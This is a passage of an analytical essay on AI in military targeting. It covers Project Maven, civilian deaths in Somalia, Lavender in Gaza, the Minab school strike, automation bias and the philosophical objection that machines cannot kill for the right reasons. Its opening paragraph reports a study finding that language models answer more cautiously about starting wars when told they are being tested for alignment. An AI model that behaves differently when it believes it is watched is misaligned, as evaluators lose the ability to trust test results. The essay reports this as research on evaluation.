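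A model may also behave better in a test when it is told that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 more recent models how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to start a war under various conditions. The average answer was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when a sentence was added telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. The chance of winning had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without that sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models with it. This was mainly because the chance of winning mattered less, as the relative weight of civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall. Starting a war is a different decision from choosing a target, but a model that reacted in the same way to a test of lawful targeting could do better in the test than in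 use.

In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue that states should test the model together with its data and interface, the officers who use it, their chain of command and the pace of operations, rather than by itself. A model that does acceptably on a fixed set of questions may do much worse when it produces thousands of outputs and officers have only seconds to judge each one.

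## What does the record of use in war show?

Since 2017, armed forces have used machine learning to find targets in Iraq, Syria, Somalia, Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, but they have published very little about how often it was wrong. Most public information comes from leaks, journalists, monitoring groups and accounts of a Pentagon inquiry that is still secret. The best-known estimate of a deployed system's precision comes from anonymous Israeli officers, and the Israeli army disputes their account.

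### Project Maven and the vehicle at Barisha

The Pentagon started Project Maven because its drones and satellites recorded far more than its analysts could watch. In 2022 a satellite company's chief technology officer estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over the main role.

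The name "Maven" now covers both the detection software and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for using it. The platform combines detections with other intelligence on one map, and an officer can order a strike from the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using it matched a targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS concludes that the system speeds up decisions without making them less rigorous, because analysts still check the labels. But a team of 20 has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

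One early strike shows how software can contribute to a death without mislabelling anything. In October 2019, US special forces raided the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, recounts from Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters hit the vehicle as it drove through the village of Barisha, killing two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. A third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and told NPR that they were driving home from work at an olive press.

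The US military rejected Barakat's claim. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is true, the software detected a real vehicle, and an accuracy test would count that as a success. People judged that the vehicle was a threat. But without the detection, they might never have had to judge it, and the three men might have got home. Software that finds more objects gives commanders more chances to misjudge one, even if every detection is correct.

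### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Shabibi's investigation for the Intercept and Airwars compared the two years before that date with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
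| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase in civilian deaths. If the later strikes had killed civilians at the earlier rate per strike, at least 60 would have died, compared with 25 in the earlier period. That difference makes up about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

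The rules for strikes had also changed. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. Donald Bolduc, a now-retired general who commanded US special operations in Africa at the time, said that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

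Looser rules alone would lead to more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike, and an unreliable targeting system might cause the same two changes. The two explanations are hard to separate by date, because the new rules already covered about nine of the 24 months before Maven arrived. To separate them, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with other strikes under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, and the Intercept itself calls it nearly impossible to establish AI's role across enough cases.

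Chance could also explain part of the change. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk per strike had stayed the same, a gap this large would still appear about a quarter of the time. The rise in the number of strikes is much too large to be due to chance.

The death counts are disputed. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths since 2007 at 91 to 167, counting only incidents with fair or confirmed evidence, while US forces had confirmed five. The new analysis counts at least 104 deaths in four years alone, so it apparently draws on a wider or newer set of incidents.

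Shabibi writes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This fairly answers advocates who say it did, but the same data cannot show that Maven increased harm. Palantir told the Intercept and Airwars that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

Maven's early detection software did badly in places unlike those in its training data, though accounts of where that data came from conflict. Americans for Responsible Innovation traced the data to Afghanistan, but Shabibi (2026) says in *Maven's dawn* that the models first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Somalia may therefore have resembled the training data more than most countries did. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration into military units, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than other American conflicts at the time.

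### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on an Israeli program called Lavender. His sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said that it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, using features such as being in a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

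According to Abraham's sources, the army approved wide use of these lists after staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were correct. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were wrongly listed.

There are several reasons to doubt that the measured error rate held. A random sample of 300 names would leave it uncertain by about three percentage points in either direction. The officers also said that the threshold for marking someone changed during the war, and a lower threshold normally reduces precision. The checkers could only compare the list with the army's own idea of a militant. One source said that the training data used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers, whom the law normally protects.

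The sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in those roles. This check can catch a woman whom the program marked by mistake, but not a man with a militant's old phone. Reviewing all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and 18,500 hours at half an hour each.

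Even when the list correctly named a militant, many civilians could die. Abraham reported that the army often bombed suspects at home with their families, using another program to learn when they had arrived, and that in the first weeks it accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant. People made these decisions about proportionality, and a more accurate list would not have changed them.

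The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to check that an attack would be lawful. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Later in April 2024 the Guardian reported on a 2023 talk in which an Israeli colonel described using machine learning to find new suspected militants from data on known ones. The talk makes it more plausible that such a tool existed, but the error rate, the 20 seconds and the account of how officers used the scores still rest on Abraham's sources.

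### The last few hundred metres in Ukraine

Software in Ukraine usually does a narrower job. Many attack drones there are small aircraft that a pilot steers by video, and the radio link often fails near the target because of jamming or because hills and buildings block the signal. With terminal guidance like the Switchblade's, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and approves the attack, and the software completes the dive even if the link fails.

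Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. She found that developers left the choice of target and the decision to attack to the operator. There is less reporting on more independent drones. In October 2023, New Scientist reported that the Ukrainian company Saker said its drones had attacked vehicles autonomously on a small scale.

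Guidance this reliable also makes a pilot who mistakes an ambulance for an army lorry more likely to hit it. If the pilot cannot call off the attack after losing the link, terminal guidance also removes a chance to correct the mistake. But a drone that can hold its course without a signal is less likely to fall on a bystander than one that cannot. Mistaking a civilian vehicle for a military one is also less likely near the front line, because most vehicles within a few kilometres of it are military. Using the same software over a town removes that advantage.

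Even when people make the final choice, they may rely on information that other people or programs prepared. A Ukrainian drone developer said in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) that an American strike in Iran had exposed a danger already familiar from semi-autonomous warfare.

### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The available evidence suggests they were American Tomahawk cruise missiles, which no other country in the war is known to operate, as Just Security notes. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with the help of the Maven Smart System.

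The school had once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Air Force Times reports that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show a wall appearing between the school and the rest of the compound between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media. A playground and sports markings were visible from above.

American intelligence databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's inquiry, states that some analysts had noticed the changes but nobody entered them in the main targeting database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that others missed an analyst's note and that computer systems did not share data. Low priority may have contributed to the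 failure to update the records, since the New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which was responsible for the outdated target coding, had long paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy.

Early accounts disagreed about whether AI was to blame. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that, according to former officials and others familiar with the campaign, the error began with the people who compile target lists years in advance. The naval compound had probably been on such a list for a long time. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike, but they had little reason to doubt the listing unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. If something had looked odd, they could have asked for software to compare the images pixel by pixel, but it is unclear whether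 anyone did.

Bloomberg's account in September gave AI a larger role. Officials told its reporters that investigators had found outdated intelligence, a misclassified site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

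These accounts can be reconciled. If a database lists a school as a naval facility, software that ranks targets from the database can work as designed and still recommend the school. In that case, the false entry was a human failure, and the software passed it on faster, and alongside many more targets, than officers could have managed before. A human could also have made the final decision without any information that contradicted the recommendation. Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the strike, because a closer look at the images or even an internet search would have revealed the school. That is probably right, but it supports using software to look for reasons not to strike.

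The role of language models is less clear. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's model Claude, which operated inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude helps identify points of interest for military intelligence but does not directly create targets. Neither account shows that Claude had any part in selecting the school.

The reported death toll has fallen since the first weeks. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead, and Air Force Times reported at least 168. A United Nations mission later counted 157 and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the most recent figure of 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Outlook India puts the number of children at 123.

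The Pentagon began an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports CNN's finding that the military had delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike. An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school site, but when lawmakers demanded the findings in July, the administration had still not directly accepted blame. The findings were still secret on November 26. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

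### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Officials often answer worries about targeting software by pointing out that a person approves every strike. How much protection this gives depends on how many wrong nominations the person rejects. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the wrong ones and approve all the right ones, the force carries out 950 strikes, of which 50 are wrong:

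wrong strikes = nominations × share that are wrong × share of errors that reviewers miss = 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 50

Review has improved precision from 90% to about 95% by catching 50 of the 100 errors in 1,000 nominations. But suppose the force previously made only 100 nominations in the same period, with the same 10% error rate, and reviewers had time to catch eight of the ten errors. That left two wrong strikes, compared with 50 now. To get back to two, reviewers would have to catch 98 of the 100 errors while handling ten times as many nominations.

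Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators in the Iran war had very little time to review targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, although many people can review targets at once and much of the list was drawn up before the war.

Experiments on automation bias give some idea of how many errors people catch. In a 1999 study, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated cockpit using gauges that were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid told them to do something that the gauges contradicted, they did it about 65% of the time. Reviewers who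 followed wrong recommendations at that rate would catch only about 35 of the 100 wrong nominations.

Experienced airline pilots had the same problem in a related study that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire warning in a simulator shut the engine down, though the other instruments showed no fire. But shutting down one engine is fairly cautious, so this result may exaggerate how readily the pilots would have followed bad advice to do something dangerous.

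Other studies find weaker effects. *Automation bias: a systematic review* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled experiments on software that advises doctors and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. A doctor who errs in 20% of cases without help would err in about 25% with bad advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft in a simulated military task. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust its advice, people with a little experience relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. Training may therefore help. None of these experiments measured officers approving real strikes, so the 50% in the example could be too high or too low.

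People can also misread correct information from a machine. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that was marked as a fighter on the crew's screen. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly recorded the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. One of them had earlier picked up a military transponder code, probably from an aircraft on the ground at the airport the plane had left, and linked it to the airliner. The ship was fighting Iranian boats, and the captain had only minutes to decide whether to fire. The investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data without realising it.

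The Vincennes crew trusted a wrong label but overlooked a correct altitude, and both mistakes supported their belief that they were under attack. This makes the case a less clear example of automation bias than people often suggest. A more accurate display might not have saved the airliner if the crew had read it the same way. Larry Lewis, the civilian-harm analyst, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it only copies the way a military already works.

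### When reviewers see the same stale data

A perfectly attentive reviewer can still approve the wrong target if the evidence on the screen is wrong. Suppose that 40 of the 100 wrong nominations in the earlier example come from outdated database entries like the one for Minab. The other 60 are mistakes that a careful person can see in the image, such as a pipe that the software misidentified as a gun.

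If each reviewer has current evidence, let each catch half of all the errors that reach them. If the reviewers see only the outdated entries, let each still catch half of the visible mistakes but only 5% of the outdated entries, since those look consistent. Adding reviewers one after another then gives these numbers of wrong strikes:

| Reviewers in turn | With current evidence | With the same stale entries |
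|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 68 |
| 2 | 25 | 51 |
| 3 | 13 | 42 |

With three reviewers and stale data, 34 of the 42 remaining errors come from the database. Adding reviewers would barely reduce that number because they would rely on the same data, just as a second copy of a classifier repeats the first one's errors. The table also overstates how much reviewers help, because it assumes that each one judges independently, when the third officer to see a target knows that two others have approved it.

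Checking a target nomination against different evidence would help more than requiring another approval. At Minab, that evidence could have been a recent satellite image compared with an old one, the analyst's note, or the school's website. Central Command's new AI checks could catch similar errors if they search sources like these, but if they only compare a nomination with the database it came from, they will confirm the mistake. Searches will also sometimes flag a real military site because a school with a similar name is nearby, and someone will then have to spend time resolving the conflict.

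Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. He considers it riskier for nobody to check the results afterwards than for a machine, or a human, to make the decision. Without those checks, a force cannot know whether its reviewers are catching half of the errors or almost none.

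## What is the argument that machines cannot kill for the right reasons?

Suppose engineers built an error-free autonomous weapon that attacked only people a soldier could lawfully attack. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that using it would still be objectionable, because the weapon could not kill for the right reasons. This argument does not depend on their other claim, that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a code.

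The argument is intended not to depend on faults that engineers might fix, as Danaher explains in Philosophical Disquisitions. It is also intended not to condemn driverless cars and other civilian machines that most people welcome.

### Doing the right thing for another reason

Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Fairness is also a reason to charge the child that price, but it is not the shopkeeper's reason. Acting for a reason means doing something because of a consideration, not merely doing what that consideration favours.

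If cheating children became safe and profitable, the shopkeeper might start doing it, while a fair-minded one would not. Until then, their sales records would be identical, so the difference may never show. Similarly, the classifier that relied on the dirt track produced correct labels as long as guns and dirt tracks appeared together.

A person's aim can also change what kind of act they perform. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) repeats an example that Purves and colleagues took from the philosophers Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum. Giving Mary flowers is generous if the aim is to cheer her up, but spiteful if the aim is to make her boyfriend jealous.

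Philosophers use the term "moral worth" for the credit that a right act earns when the person does it for good reasons. Julia Markovits argued in 2010 that an act has moral worth if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A woman who pulls a man out of a river because he would otherwise drown meets this standard, even if she never thinks about duty, but she doesn't meet it if she does it for a reward. Purves and colleagues say their objection fits this account, because an autonomous weapon cannot perform morally worthy actions. They also mention a "merit gap", meaning that there might be nobody to praise if such a weapon behaved admirably, though they consider this much less serious than having nobody to blame.

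An act can lack moral worth without being wrong. The shopkeeper charges the right price, and his customers have nothing to complain about. The philosopher Michael Slote would disagree, because he holds that an act is right only if it has a virtuous motive. Purves and colleagues focus on war and defend "a positive requirement to act for the right reasons" in matters of life and death. A soldier can meet this requirement and still act wrongly, for example by shooting the wrong person.

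### The argument step by step

The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Anyone who decides in war whether a person lives or dies must decide for the right reasons.
2. Deciding for a reason takes certain mental states, namely a belief paired with a desire, or the attitude of taking some consideration as a reason.
3. An autonomous weapon has none of these mental states.
4. Therefore it cannot decide for any reason, and so cannot decide for the right ones.
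5. People who use an autonomous weapon against human beings leave it to decide who lives or dies.
6. There is a serious moral objection to leaving such decisions to something that cannot make them for the right reasons.
7. Therefore there is always a serious moral objection to using autonomous weapons against human beings, though other considerations can outweigh it.

The argument needs step 6 because a machine without a mind cannot have moral duties, so the duty in step 1 has to become a duty of the people who build and use the weapon. Purves and colleagues similarly acknowledge, when discussing driverless cars, that asking what a car should do in an emergency may be as confused as asking what an avalanche should do, and that it may be more precise to ask what the car's programmers should have designed it to do.

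### What it takes to act for a reason

Suppose a soldier sees an enemy on a stretcher and lowers his rifle. On an account associated with the philosopher Donald Davidson, he acts for a reason if a desire and a belief together cause his action. Here, he wants to spare people who cannot fight, and he believes that the man on the stretcher cannot fight. The desire and belief must also cause the action in the ordinary way. If a sniper's wish to fire makes his hand shake so badly that the gun goes off, he has not fired for that reason.

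Other philosophers think that acting for a reason means taking some consideration as a reason. The soldier treats the man's injury as counting against shooting him. He may also want revenge, but he does not treat that desire as a reason to shoot. T. M. Scanlon thinks that taking something as a reason is basically having a belief-like attitude that it counts as one. Mark Schroeder thinks it means that the consideration strikes the person as salient, so that he finds himself thinking about it when he thinks about the action.

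An autonomous weapon could hold its fire too. Its program might subtract points for a stretcher, which would push the man's score below the threshold for an attack. Purves and colleagues deny that this involves any desire to spare the man, or any attitude toward his injury. Two of them, Purves and Jenkins, later explained why in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, written with Michael Skerker. They say that beliefs and desires probably require some kind of phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to have them. In their 2015 paper, Purves and colleagues say that only a small minority of thinkers are confident that machines could replicate a human mind.

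The stretcher lowered the score, and that is the reason why the weapon held its fire. But a "reason why" can be just a cause, as rust can be the reason why a bridge collapsed. In a note in *Robot warfare*, Madock (2024) says that autonomous weapons will have reasons for their decisions, although not humanlike ones. If he means causes, Purves and colleagues can agree. They disagree with Robert Sparrow, the critic who worries about responsibility, because he assumes that advanced weapons will have desires, beliefs and values in at least a loose sense.

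The 2015 paper is about machines with a narrow set of abilities, which could select targets but could not play chess or pass as human in conversation. Armed forces now use language models, which can discuss at length why a soldier should spare a man on a stretcher. This does not refute step 3, because someone can talk about a reason without acting for it, just as the shopkeeper could speak well about fairness without being moved by it. Philosophers who define beliefs and desires by what these states do, rather than by how they feel, pose a stronger challenge. On their definition, a sufficiently complex machine might have both.

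### The racist soldier and the sociopathic soldier

Purves and colleagues support the requirement in step 1 with two imaginary soldiers. In Madock's account, the first is a racist soldier who fights in a just war, such as a war of self-defence, because he hates the enemy. He kills scores of enemy soldiers but always obeys the rules of distinction and proportionality. A better soldier might have killed the same people from a sense of duty, regretting that it was necessary.

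Most readers will feel that something is wrong here, although the man attacks only lawful targets. Purves and colleagues think the likely explanation is that he acts for the wrong reasons. They conclude that it would be wrong to deploy either him or autonomous weapons, because neither would act for the right reasons.

A weapon cannot hate anyone, so the racist soldier may be objectionable for a reason that does not apply to weapons. The case of the sociopathic soldier, which Dombrovszki quotes in full, is meant to show that a soldier can be objectionable without hatred. This soldier is completely unmoved by the harm he does to others. He gets no pleasure from it, but he gives no weight to harm to others when he decides what to do. When an aggressive neighbour invades his country, giving it a just cause for war, he joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders. He kills scores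 of enemy soldiers without any recognition that their suffering is morally bad. He obeys distinction and proportionality, though not for moral reasons. He is an effective soldier because he follows orders well and the harm does not trouble him.

Madock describes this soldier as killing "indiscriminately", but the example works only if all his victims are lawful targets, so that the main thing left to object to is how he decides. If he killed civilians, their deaths would be enough to explain why deploying him is wrong.

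| | Attacks only lawful targets | Acts from hatred | Acts for moral reasons | Acts for any reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious soldier | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Racist soldier | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sociopathic soldier | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Flawless autonomous weapon | Yes | No | No | No |

If the sociopathic soldier is still troubling, hatred cannot be the whole problem, and the lack of moral reasons may be objectionable by itself. But the soldier is an imperfect match for the weapon because he is a person, and people normally expect each other to care about the harm they do. He also acts for some reasons, such as his love of orders. Readers may also doubt that he would keep obeying the rules if ordered to break them, so part of their unease may be ordinary fear about what he will do next.

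Purves and colleagues assume that he cannot appreciate moral reasons, as many people believe of psychopaths. They acknowledge evidence that psychopaths instead recognise moral facts but are not moved by them. He would fail the requirement either way, but he is more like a machine if he cannot appreciate moral reasons.

They compare the unease about the sociopathic soldier to the philosopher Bernard Williams's complaint about utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever has the best overall results. In his example, a traveller named Jim can save nineteen captives only by shooting a twentieth himself. Williams thought the utilitarian answer, that Jim should shoot, was probably right, but he objected that the theory made it seem obvious. The soldier may likewise be right to fire but see nothing difficult about it.

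Armies already include some sociopaths because they are hard to screen out. Purves and colleagues find this regrettable, but they distinguish between expecting a few to get through and deliberately sending large numbers of them to war. Similarly, they argue that if a government made it official policy to deploy racist soldiers, nobody could dismiss the soldiers' hatred as a private failing. An army that bought thousands of autonomous weapons would also be adopting a policy.

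One might reply that letting a machine kill is kinder, since a machine would not suffer afterwards from having made a terrible choice. Purves and colleagues accept this as a possible benefit, but they do not think it makes sociopaths or machines preferable to ordinary soldiers. They think it means society should take more care to recruit people who are reasonably capable of making such choices.

### Right intention, from Augustine to Nagel

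Just war theory concerns when a war is morally justified and how people may fight it. It requires a state going to war to have the right intention as well as a just cause. A ruler who uses an enemy raid as an excuse to seize a province may have a just cause, but his intention is wrong. This requirement applies to the decision to go to war, which autonomous weapons do not make. Purves and colleagues therefore need a requirement that applies to each decision to kill on the battlefield.

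Skerker and colleagues draw on Augustine. Around the year 418, he wrote to the Roman general Boniface that a soldier should want peace and kill because he has to, not because he wants to. Elsewhere he condemned the desire to do harm, the cruelty of revenge and the lust for power. Thomas Aquinas quoted that condemnation in the thirteenth century when he made right intention one of his conditions for a just war. According to the scholar Gregory Reichberg, whom Skerker and colleagues cite, Aquinas was chiefly concerned with "the inner dispositions that should guide our conduct in war".

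Augustine's list of evil motives is a problem for the argument, because a machine has none of them. A rule against killing from hatred or ambition would favour autonomous weapons over many human armies. The argument needs a requirement that killing be done for good reasons, and the letter to Boniface comes closer to stating one. Skerker and colleagues concede that the objection "cuts both ways", since something that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. They add that if most soldiers kill from evil motives, a concern about wrong reasons would favour replacing them with machines. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) bases a defence of autonomous weapons on this point.

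Skerker and colleagues also see a concern with reasons in the doctrine of double effect. This doctrine can allow a pilot to bomb a weapons factory while foreseeing that some neighbours will die, but not to bomb the neighbours to frighten the workers. The pilot's aim makes a moral difference even if the same number of people would die.

Nagel makes a related claim in his 1972 essay "War and Massacre", the source of Sparrow's worry about disrespect. He describes war as a relation between persons and thinks that hostile treatment of someone must be justified by facts about that person. A soldier may shoot a machine-gunner because the man is firing at him, but may not shoot the man's children to make him stop.

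Purves and colleagues cite Nagel to support a requirement on soldiers' reasons, but Skerker and colleagues later read his argument as mainly about the person under attack. On their reading, the attacker respects that person by targeting him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, and not for his ethnicity or for being in a certain area. They think a sophisticated autonomous weapon could make that distinction. If so, a flawless weapon could meet Nagel's standard without having any reasons, though Skerker and colleagues add that Nagel must have been assuming a human attacker.

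The law of war does not require right intention for going to war, and some writers justify this by the difficulty of knowing what anyone intends. One might also think that soldiers' motives do not matter because soldiers act for the state. Purves and colleagues reply that people still care about a police officer's intentions when she carries out her official duties. Dombrovszki thinks it may be enough for commanders to have the right intention when they give the order.

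### An objection that accuracy cannot remove

Purves and colleagues describe their objection to autonomous weapons as pro tanto, meaning that it always counts against using one but can be outweighed. It could be outweighed, for example, if the weapon made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers do. If nothing outweighs it, using the weapon could be wrong all things considered.

Some critics describe the conclusion as stronger than this. Madock and *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* both say the argument concludes that deploying such weapons is impermissible. An example of a good use of autonomous weapons would refute that version, but the original allows for such cases.

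Suppose a force can carry out the same operation in four ways. Assume for now that all its soldiers act for the right reasons:

| Who selects the targets | Lawful targets killed | Others killed by mistake | Killed by something that cannot act for a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 180 | 20 | 0 |
| A weapon as accurate as the soldiers | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| A more accurate weapon | 180 | 5 | 185 |
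| A flawless weapon | 180 | 0 | 180 |

Objections based on error weaken as the weapon improves and disappear in the last row, but the objection about reasons still applies to all 180 deaths there. When the weapon is only as accurate as the soldiers, this objection counts against using it, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer it. The more accurate weapon spares 15 people whom the soldiers would have killed by mistake, and Purves and colleagues allow that such a gain might outweigh the objection. Their pro tanto conclusion does not by itself determine whether saving 15 lives is enough, or whether saving one would be. Until someone says how much weight the objection carries, a government that thinks its weapons are safer can accept the whole argument and still deploy them.

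The table would also change if many of the soldiers were like the racist one. Some of the people in the first row would then die for the wrong reasons, which would be an objection to the soldiers too.

Greater accuracy cannot remove the objection, but step 3 would be false for a machine that really had beliefs and desires, or that could take a person's suffering as a reason. Purves and colleagues think such a machine would raise even stranger questions. If it were an excellent moral agent, people might have to hand over all their moral decisions to it, and some philosophers believe that no benefit could make up for losing that much control over one's own life.

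### Smart landmines and driverless cars

An ordinary landmine explodes under a soldier or a child. A "smart" mine that could tell them apart would explode only under soldiers. The argument seems to count against the smart mine, even though it is the better one, because only the smart mine chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. Purves and colleagues accept that the smart mine faces a serious objection that the ordinary one escapes, but they deny that this makes the ordinary mine better overall, because using it often violates the rule of distinction. They say the smart mine would be a moral improvement in that respect.

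This is a reasonable answer if the objection is pro tanto, but a lot depends on what "chooses" means. A typical anti-tank mine explodes under a heavy vehicle and not under a person on foot, yet few people would say it chooses its victims. A camera and a classifier make the mine better at sorting but don't give it beliefs or desires. If the smart mine chooses and the anti-tank mine does not, Purves and colleagues need to explain where choosing begins. If neither mine chooses, the people who laid it do, and they can have reasons.

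Driverless cars are a harder case for the argument, because Purves and colleagues hoped to avoid condemning them. A car whose brakes fail may have to hit either a cyclist or a group of pedestrians, and it can no more act for reasons than a weapon can. Dombrovszki summarises two replies from Purves and colleagues. The first is that people build driverless cars for peaceful purposes, such as making traffic safer, so deadly choices are not part of their everyday use. The second is that the cars would make such choices only rarely, while an autonomous weapon would make them continually because that is its purpose.

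The cars may also have great advantages. Purves and colleagues mention that by 2014 Google's driverless cars had covered over 700,000 miles on public roads without an accident, while they would expect a human driver to have about 2.5 accidents over that distance. (If accidents happen at random, a human driver would have about an 8% chance of matching that record.) Purves and colleagues attribute the benefit of such cars to fewer factual and practical mistakes, and the same kind of advantage could outweigh the objection to a weapon.

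Both replies explain why the objection might matter less for cars, but the car with failed brakes still makes a deadly choice without a reason. Dombrovszki does not find the distinction between weapons and cars persuasive. Purves and colleagues say they would not be very worried if the distinction failed, because people should set "a high bar" for any artificial intelligence that could make morally serious decisions, and perhaps no autonomous system could meet it. That position is consistent, but it means the objection no longer applies only to weapons. It would also apply to a hospital program that decided which of two patients got the last ventilator.

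## Does it matter whether a weapon acts for the right reasons?

Garry Young defends autonomous weapons in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill*, arguing first that a weapon that does not act for reasons cannot kill out of hatred. Young compares the weapons with regular troops, who will probably but not certainly act for the right reasons, and with ideal troops, who always do. Judging by reasons alone, Young ranks the weapons above regular troops but below ideal troops. If the weapons preserved human life, they might be preferable even to ideal troops.

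The result for regular troops depends on how bad it is to kill for no reason at all. Suppose soldiers kill 100 lawful targets, 90 of them for the right reasons and 10 out of hatred, and a weapon would kill the same 100 for no reason. If there is nothing wrong with killing for no reason, the weapon is clearly better. But Purves and colleagues, who made the original argument, think that this is objectionable too. Let h stand for how objectionable a killing from hatred is, and n for how objectionable a killing for no reason is. The weapon is then preferable only if

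10h > 100n, or h > 10n

Real soldiers also kill from motives that are neither hateful nor especially moral. If 40 of the other 90 killings were done mainly because of orders, and these are no better than the weapon's killings, h has to be only six times n. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the disagreement depends on them. Young's argument is strongest against a brutal or indifferent army, but an army's records of whom it killed would not reveal its soldiers' motives.

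### Whose reasons count?

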